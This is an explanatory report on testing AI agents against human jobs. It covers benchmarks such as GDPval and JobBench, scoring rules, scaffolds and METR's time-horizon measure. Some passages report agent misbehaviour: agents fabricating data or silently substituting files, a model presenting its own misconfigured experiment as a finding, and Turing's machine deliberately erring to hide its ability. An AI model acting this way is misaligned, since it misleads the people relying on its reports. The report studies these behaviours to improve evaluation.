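# Evaluating AI agents as substitutes for human roles and as new kinds of systems

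## AI agents as stand-ins for workers and as a different kind of system

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies now give agents work that used to go to programmers, analysts and bookkeepers, and researchers often test agents the way an employer might test an applicant. For example, they give an agent a task from an accountant's week and compare its result with a professional's. But unlike an accountant, the same model may be running as thousands of copies at once, some of them reading and writing the same files, and nobody can predict from the accounting score how the copies will behave together.

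### Models, agents and copies

Every agent runs on a *model*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a model in its glossary as a computer program, often developed by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. Learning produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can run them on as many machines as they can pay for. Each running session is an *instance*, or copy. Two instances of one model have identical weights and differ only in their surroundings and in what each has read and done.

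Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. This software is usually called scaffolding, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and one such setup is a *scaffold*. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while keeping the model and its reasoning setting the same. One scaffold had the agent stop and report when it ran into difficulty, then carry on. It raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but it also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. Test results that identify only the model therefore leave out part of what produced the score.

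A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, typically a word or a piece of one. Token counts measure how much computation a run used, and so roughly what it cost.

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Baselines are less common than talk of "human-level" AI suggests. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text, and found a human baseline in 49 of them. Only one of the 49 stated how much time its human participants had, and only one gave their screen resolution, so when a model beats such a baseline, readers know very little about the people it outperformed.

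### The job question and the system question

A tester can ask whether an agent can do a given job instead of a person (the job question). A tester can also ask what a system does at its real scale and in its real surroundings, with all the instances, files, tools and people that involves (the system question).

Employers, economists and anyone worried about a layoff want to know whether an AI agent can do a person's job. The question is also convenient for researchers because the tasks already exist, and people have shown that they are possible and worth doing. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has given this as a reason researchers like to copy human abilities. A professional's work also provides a standard that outsiders understand. However, the answer covers only one agent on one task at a time.

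Evaluating AI agents as a new kind of system can test properties that no single agent has, such as a group's ability to combine its members' changes to one body of code. In the experiments in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave groups of up to 80 agents a shared forum and code repository and left them to build a game for 12 hours. But such tests cost more and have no agreed unit, and the tester has to guess what the real surroundings will be. Anthropic says it is very uncertain how such systems will look at scale.

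Some people try to get from the job question to the system question by multiplication. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It put the daily output of OpenAI's GPT-5 model at about 19 trillion tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of some 240,000 tokens, which gives:

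19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same output equals the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. A different method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

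All of these figures start from the same company's hardware. They differ in the rate used to convert a machine's output into days of human work, and there is no reason to expect one rate to hold for translation, debugging and bookkeeping. Epoch AI adds that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because agents cannot do everything that people do.

A later figure from OpenAI is easy to misread in the same way. The company reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this meant 24.8 hours of running time, including that of agents launched by other agents, and not the output of three extra colleagues.

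### From the imitation game to the replacement paradigm

The practice of measuring machines against people predates the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the experimenter checks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

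Turing recognized a problem with judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so perhaps a machine could do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. He later considered whether a machine's accuracy at arithmetic might give it away, and replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721, an error Turing doesn't comment on. Even in this early test, a machine could need to hide what it did better than people in order to score well.

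In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" that would judge programs by whether they could perform the jobs people ordinarily do, rather than by conversation. In the passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. He later relaxed the test to count jobs that machines could do even if nobody had automated them, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had.

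*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, took up the idea and sketched a version with a vocational exam for each job on a standard list. To count as "human-level", an AI would have to pass them all, which MIRI conceded was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could.

Machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. They have applied this standard to language tests and to games such as Go and StarCraft. Exams written for people can also be used to test AI systems, but the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that they can mislead. These exams were designed to tell people apart or to judge whether a human candidate was fit for a task. An exam for bookkeepers does not need to test abilities that every bookkeeper has, such as remembering what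 a client asked for the day before.

The most influential criticism of the goal of copying human abilities came from economics. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that machines built this way become substitutes for workers, who then lose bargaining power to whoever controls the machines. He argued that machines that extend human abilities, by contrast, leave people indispensable. The trap is a situation in which people without power cannot improve their position.

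He also objected to "human-level" as a measure because it implies that intelligence lies on one scale, perhaps with people at the top, yet a pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than anyone alive. In his best example, Jeff Bezos could have replaced the cashiers in existing bookshops with robots, which would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books. A careful test of robots against cashiers would have produced an accurate result but missed this much more important change.

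In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) named the habit of evaluating AI as a substitute for workers the "Replacement Paradigm". They would rather have researchers measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI. They would keep solo tests as a fast, cheap first screening, but they object that the field often treats whether AI can do a person's job as the only question worth asking. Their alternative still assumes a person on the team, so, like the Replacement Paradigm, it does not cover a group of agents working overnight unsupervised.

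### Where agents and workers part ways

Executives have adopted the language of employment. At Davos in January 2025, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said that the chief executives present would be the last to manage an all-human workforce. Axios' *The AI personification trap* countered that an agent is no more a worker than a typewriter is, and that part of the appeal of an "AI worker" is that it will never ask for a raise, take sick leave or go on strike. The typewriter comparison understates what agents can do, since they can plan and open a browser. But agents do differ from human workers, and in more ways than the people selling them mention.

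The first difference is that AI agents can be copied. A firm needs only the hardware to add a thousand instances of an agent, while it would have to find and train a thousand new accountants. One person can also use many instances in parallel. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 the heaviest 1 percent of its own daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agent setups. The agents were 88.3 to 96.6 percent faster and cost 90.4 to 96.2 percent less, but their work was worse. They ran on models from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the result on quality should not be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

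Low prices per task do not keep the total bill low, because people run more tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending over $600 a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000.

Shared weights have no real counterpart in a workforce. Thirty new programmers differ in their education and bad habits. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and had them build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch, which is a separate line of work within the shared code. This did no great harm, but many agents can make the same wrong decision in the same way.

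The remaining differences are things that agents lack. They do not tire, which makes them useful for long jobs but also means that an agent with a badly worded instruction will keep following it when a person would have stopped and reconsidered. Anthropic also writes that they have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". An accountant who invents a receipt risks dismissal, a lawsuit and the end of a career. None of that can happen to an instance of a model, and any legal liability has to fall on the people or companies that built or deployed it.

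### Two kinds of error

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) names two mistakes evaluators can make when comparing models with people. *Anthropomorphic bias* is crediting a model with human qualities without justification. *Anthropocentric bias* is holding a model to human standards without justification, and refusing to recognise a real ability because it differs from the human one.

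The anthropomorphic error is easy to commit with a job-based test, because testers don't think to examine qualities they take for granted in a professional. Someone who cannot open a client's file will normally say so. Wang and colleagues found that some agents that could not read a user's file fetched a different one instead, and others made up data to produce a plausible result. A tester who checks only that a finished spreadsheet exists will wrongly assume that such an agent was honest.

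The anthropocentric error can come from details of a test as ordinary as its instructions. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people did better than language models at keeping track of subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received training and feedback beforehand. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. A tight token limit can also cause this error, since a model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out more reasoning first.

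It is also a mistake to mark down a method just because it is strange. The agents in the freelancer study wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, which people did by eye with a mouse. That is a reason to inspect the designs closely, but it does not by itself show that the agents cannot design.

Comparisons with AI agents can also overstate human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows the term "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to judge nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence, so that a model's mistakes count against it but a person's are excused as lapses of attention. Measuring real people under matching conditions corrects this bias, but most of the benchmarks in the *HumanVQA* audit included no human measurements.

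The same test can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists the use of benchmarks originally meant for humans among five anthropomorphic assumptions that shape research on language models. If a model passes such a benchmark, people may assume that it has everything else a successful human candidate would have. If it fails, they may assume that it lacks the ability, even if it lacked only examples or tokens. A test written for one person also has no items on what happens when the candidate is copied, because people can't be copied.

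There is a reasonable case for comparing models with people, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking that runs on language, and models learn from what people have written. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research probably has to begin with this comparison, provided researchers use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. That seems about right for agents. An accountant's task is a sensible place to start, provided the tester also checks separately for the honesty, memory and fear of consequences that an accountant would have brought to the job without being asked.

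## How tests built from human jobs work

To build a test from a human job, researchers choose an occupation, such as accounting, get a task from someone who does it for a living, gather the files, find out what good work looks like and decide how to grade it. Each choice affects the score. In October 2026, the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on one job-based test, while the highest score reported on another earlier that year was 15.8 percent. Much of that gap comes from how researchers built the tests.

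### From an occupation to a score

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product, and in each chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. The task lists came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that also rates how important and frequent each task is. OpenAI's GPT-4o model labeled each task digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by those ratings, were digital. That left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

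Tests can also choose occupations by what workers want to hand over. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI agent to take over each of their duties. It kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and ended up with 35. The two methods lead to different tasks. For reporters, GDPval has the agent edit an article using a prepared packet of sources. Reporters in the survey most wanted to hand over fact-checking, so JobBench has the agent compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance and work out which communities are at risk.

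GDPval's tasks came from experts who had 14 years of experience on average and had passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert wrote a request based on real work and supplied the finished product, and other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, instead uses jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients on the platform Upwork. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider this more realistic than having experts devise tasks. However, raters had to be able to judge the results by eye or ear, so the collection leans toward animation, 3D models and design.

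The researchers then package the task with its files. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks come with at least one file, such as a spreadsheet, a technical drawing or an audio recording. The package normally contains everything the agent needs and very little else. APEX-Agents, a test from Mercor, which sells evaluation data, is deliberately messier. Agents must find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' files.

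The expert's finished product serves as GDPval's human baseline. Experts also reported how long the work took, and reviewers corrected figures that looked wrong. For the 220 tasks OpenAI published, the average was 404 minutes, which would cost $361 at the median wage for each occupation. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index reported an average of 29 hours. People may misremember their hours, but Brand and Burnham note that the reported times correlate well with what clients paid.

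In GDPval, an expert from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranks the work. Each comparison takes over an hour. The grading is not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's model, Grok, sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23 percent of the new ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. The result on any single task is therefore fairly unreliable, although the noise partly averages out over 220 tasks with nine comparisons each.

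Other tests replace the human expert with a list of requirements, usually called a rubric, and often use an AI model to do the checking. Li and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast as the grader for JobBench. Grading a full run cost about $2, compared with around $40 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the two graders' scores were within 0.7 percent of each other. This agreement supports using the cheaper grader, though it would not reveal a mistake that both models make.

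The last step is to average over tasks, normally with equal weight for each task, whatever it is worth. GDPval's published tasks range in estimated value from $12.59 to $4,114.20, and a win on any of them adds the same amount to the score. A 70 percent score therefore does not mean that a model can do 70 percent of the work by value.

### Five tests and their scores

| Test | Size | Grading | Newest score |
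|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | Experts compare the work blind with a professional's | 74% wins and ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Raters decide whether the work is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | More than 1,500 tasks, 55 occupations | Code checks the results | Below 25% (July 2026) |
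| JobBench | 130 tasks, 35 occupations | An AI model checks groups of requirements | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks in five areas of Epoch AI's work | Share of the requirements for an employee's work | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

GDPval's figure is the oldest in the table, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 led when the test launched in 2025, with work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

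Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen faster in relative terms. The best agent at launch completed 2.5 percent of projects, and the top score was still only 4 percent in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

Some of this rise is due to better scaffolds. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an agent in the newer setup gets up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticizes its draft as a demanding client would. More time and software had not been enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored 4 percent.

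Grading by code is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it works better for a tax calculation than for an advertising campaign. Agents' Last Exam comes from a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The College Fix, a news site about universities, reported that every agent in the study, including one running on Claude Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his regular tasks to agents, reasoning that Epoch AI could repeat the trial to see how much they improved. The agents failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version that includes graphic design, data tools and planning experiments. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each of six models got its own workspace,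 a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

The mistakes are more informative than the 65 percent. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A good researcher might also set the token limit too low, but would be expected to notice the mistake before writing up the result. In a newer round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

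### One report, three scores

Suppose an agent prepares a month-end report for a small company and meets eight of the ten requirements on the grader's list. The requirements are divided into four groups, each weighted by importance.

| Group | Weight | Requirements met | Weight earned if the whole group must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash agrees with the bank statement | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Unpaid invoices are complete and dated | 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
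| Payroll totals are correct | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| The summary is clear and in the right format | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

A plain rubric average gives the agent 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. JobBench's rule gives credit for a group only if every requirement in it passes. If *w* is a group's weight and *z* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is:

score = Σ(*w* × *z*) ÷ Σ*w* = (0 + 0 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 30 percent

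An all-or-nothing rule accepts only a report with no errors, so the score is 0. In a blind comparison, the report could win or lose, because the result also depends on how good the human accountant's report was.

Each of these rules suits a different use of the work. An accountant who only wants a first draft will find the 80 percent score useful, since two corrections may take ten minutes. A company that plans to send the report straight to its bank should care about the score of zero. Li and colleagues chose their rule so that an agent would get no credit for stating the right fact after a faulty inference.

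The gap between the rules grows with the number of requirements. JobBench has about 36 per task. If an agent met each one with a probability of 95 percent, and the failures were independent, its chance of a flawless result would be:

0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16

So an agent with a rubric average of 95 percent would complete only about 16 percent of tasks without an error. Real failures tend to cluster, because one misread file can spoil several figures, so the share of flawless results is higher for the same average. Even so, the gap between the average score and the share of flawless results can be very large. The Decoder reported that on a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the best score of any model but fully solved just 3 percent.

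Epoch AI's 65 percent is an average score on a rubric. Epoch's staff do not consider it close to a pass, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. They also warn against concluding that AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones.

### Why one model gets such different scores

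Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.7 percent on JobBench, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 34.3 percent on JobBench. Grading rules explain part of the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores. A GDPval grader can prefer a flawed report because the expert's was worse, and the 71 percent also includes ties. JobBench grades work against groups of requirements, so a flawed report gets no credit for matching or beating an expert's.

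Task length also affects how well models do. In GDPval, they did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. (Researchers also use human working time as a measure of difficulty, called the time horizon.) Projects in the Remote Labor Index are on average about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. But length cannot fully explain the differences in results between tests, because APEX-Agents tasks take an expert only two hours and models still did much worse on them than on GDPval.

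Context is the more likely reason there. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting GDPval's requests to an average of 42 percent of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what the missing instructions should have been. Normal GDPval requests include that information, whereas working it out is often a good part of an office job.

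The Remote Labor Index's instructions are about as complete as GDPval's, so its difficulty seems to come from the kind of work it includes. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations, took the freelancer 60 hours. The early agents had to attempt such projects on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and other standard programs do not run. Brand and Burnham suspected that the first scores understated what the models could do, and the later jump in scores suggests they were right.

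The scaffold affects scores on these tests too. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 percent in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, 34.6 percent in OpenCode and 33.1 percent in OpenClaw. That spread of almost six points is larger than the gaps between several neighboring models in the ranking.

A less obvious cause is which tasks the researchers discarded. Mercor revised its APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models. Li and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their final check. They ran several agents on each task and kept it only if the agents together had met more than 90 percent of its requirements at least once. This shows that the requirements are achievable, but it also removes the tasks that no current agent could do. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.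 If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks for this reason, its average will describe only the work that agents still can't do, and it could stay flat even as agents automate more of the organization's work.

These percentages therefore don't measure the share of a job that AI can do. Changes in the score on one test over time are easier to interpret, as long as the tasks and the scaffold stay the same.

### Which jobs the tests cover

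*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of agents with the US labor market. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and had a language model match a sample of tasks from each benchmark to the occupations and activities in O\*NET. On 90 examples that people checked by hand, agreement was about 90 percent.

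The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, mostly programming, a field with 7.6 percent of US employment. Other fields involve plenty of computer work but have hardly any tests:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks cover skills unevenly too. Getting information and working with computers dominate, while dealing with other people is nearly absent, although most jobs involve it. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience. A programming task is easy to describe and easy to check by running the code, whereas it may take years to learn whether a manager was right to close a branch.

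The focus on programming is partly defensible because software can do tasks in many other fields, so an agent that gets better at writing it may also get better at bookkeeping. But that still has to be tested with bookkeeping tasks. The broad job-based tests are an attempt to do this kind of testing across many fields. GDPval's 220 public tasks touch 47.8 percent of the fields in the mapping, compared with 13 percent for the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark.

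In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They expect AI's effects to be very uneven, and they think many ordinary tasks are not worth the price of the strongest models. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be little help to a government that wants to know how AI will affect its clerks.

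### The case for these tests

Job-based tests are easy to understand. Few people can say what a score of 169 on an abstract capability index means, but an accountant can open a GDPval task and decide which of the two answers she would send to a client. She can also tell if the task is unlike her own work. Critics of these tests have mostly relied on this sort of inspection.

The tests also make it possible to compare costs, which requires knowing how long a person takes. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and does the work herself if it isn't good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review, *H* for the expert's own working time and *w* for the probability that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is:

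*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times less than the expert's 404. But a review took 109 minutes, and GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert therefore works only 1.12 times as fast. For GPT-4o, which has a win rate of 12.5 percent, the same formula gives 0.87, so she would have been faster without it.

Newer models change the result less than one might expect. With GPT-5.2 Pro's scores, and ignoring the model's own running time, work would go about 1.5 times as fast if only wins are good enough, or 1.9 times if ties are too. Even if a model won every comparison, work would go at most 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109), because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on each review. Saving more time would then require checking faster, or checking less and accepting the risk. The formula leaves out the damage a disastrous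 mistake would do. It also leaves out the time firms already spend reviewing human work, and this second omission makes the model look worse than it should.

A third use is forecasting. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, so statistics on adoption and growth come late. Tests of what agents can do may give earlier warning. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful in practice as their scores improve, but do not expect a near-perfect score to mean that a profession has disappeared. They expect jobs to change as they have for programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking.

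Hong and colleagues suggest why the economic effects might lag behind the scores and then arrive quickly. Until an agent's work meets the standard, a person has to find and fix every error. Once it does, the person can hand over the whole task, as happened with Epoch AI's charts. If they are right, forecasters should pay more attention to how many tasks agents can do to that standard than to the average score.

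### One agent, one task, one attempt

In nearly all of these tests, one agent receives one request and returns one set of files. It can't ask the client to clarify the request or get feedback on a draft, and no other agent or employee changes the same files while it works. GDPval also excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Those exclusions would remove much of most accountants' work, including the phone calls in which they find out what is wrong with the books.

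An average over single attempts also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Suppose two agents both score 50 percent, but one always succeeds on the same half of the tasks while the other has an even chance on every task. An employer could give the first agent only the half it succeeds on and stop checking its work, but would have to check everything from the second. Running each task several times would distinguish them. OpenAI ran each GDPval task three times per model, but the headline win rate combines the attempts.

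Rare errors matter more when a company uses an agent thousands of times. In GDPval, experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as giving a false diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 failed to win 61 percent of comparisons, so this would mean up to about 180 catastrophic answers in every 10,000 tasks. The test cannot show whether these would be different mistakes or the same one repeated.

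## Human working time as a measure of difficulty for AI

Job-based tests record how long a task takes a person mainly so that researchers can compare costs. METR, a research nonprofit, uses the same measurement to judge difficulty, treating tasks that take people longer as harder. It rates each AI model by its *time horizon*, the length of the tasks the model can complete.

METR's chart of AI models' time horizons against their release dates is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. METR has also studied the pace of AI research more directly, as in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart assumes that tasks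 that take people longer are also harder for AI.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. Software engineers made about four timed attempts at each task. METR discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the remaining times, which one very slow engineer affects less than the ordinary average. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. For the 29 percent of tasks without a valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

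METR then gives each model the same instructions, runs it several times on each task and has the same program score the results. If *p* is the model's probability of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, METR looks for the values of *α* and *β* that best fit the results in this formula:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The result is a logistic curve, which starts near 100 percent for very short tasks, falls most steeply in the middle and levels off near zero. At 50 percent the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so:

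time horizon = 2^(*α* ÷ *β*)

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, ten times each:

| Human time | Successes in 10 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 8 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 8% |

The best fit is *α* = 3.6 and *β* = 0.6, which gives a time horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80 percent, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the curve reaches them at about 13 minutes. An employer who needs an agent to succeed 80 percent of the time should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the one on the chart.

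Because both figures come from one curve, better results on long tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. Suppose a new version of this agent succeeds four times on the 256-minute task and three times on the 1,024-minute task, with no change on the others. Its 50 percent horizon more than doubles, to about 135 minutes. But its 80 percent horizon falls from 13 minutes to 11, even though the agent does no worse on any task. The better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve, so it passes below the old one on short tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in a note on the measure's limits and called the 80 percent figure something of an afterthought.

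### Whose hours the horizon counts

A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long the tasks take human engineers, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 64 minutes. METR's method ignores the model's own running time, so a model might finish a one-hour task in three minutes or take all night, and its horizon would be the same. In OpenAI's GDPval, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes on tasks that took experts almost seven hours.

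A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about 50 percent of hour-long tasks, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way 83 percent of the time. The figure would have been about 60 percent if the runs had been independent, with the chances given by the curve. So a good part of the uncertainty is about which hour-long tasks the model can do, and less of it is about random variation between runs. Human working time doesn't distinguish those tasks from the others, since all of them take an hour.

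A company also cannot use a time horizon to work out how much time an agent would save. METR describes that conversion as difficult because it requires estimating how people work with an agent's help, and suggests that researchers would need much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from programming tools.

### The update of November 2026

METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later models improved faster. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months on the Time Horizon 1.1 data.

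METR was also running out of long tasks. When a model can do nearly every task in a set, the few remaining failures determine where its curve crosses 50 percent. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical method had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the chart for METR on November 20, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

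A difference of a few months in the doubling time has a large effect over a year. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(12 ÷ 7)) if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment, and no program can check the answers.

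This pattern fits the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a proof or run code within seconds, so the model can make many attempts. But it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. The same lack of quick, clear feedback makes such work hard to test. METR's own staff had to judge the evaluation designs, which is slow, and outsiders have no answer key for checking those judgments.

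A curve that fits past time horizons well is still weak evidence for when models will reach a longer one. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's earlier data and found that they described the past equally well but disagreed strongly about the future, though newer data may have ruled some of them out. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a work week to a working year (about 2,000 hours, or 50 work weeks) in 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. This estimate also assumes that a year-long task is harder than a week-long one in the same way that a week-long task is harder than a day-long one.

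### How much error in the human times matters

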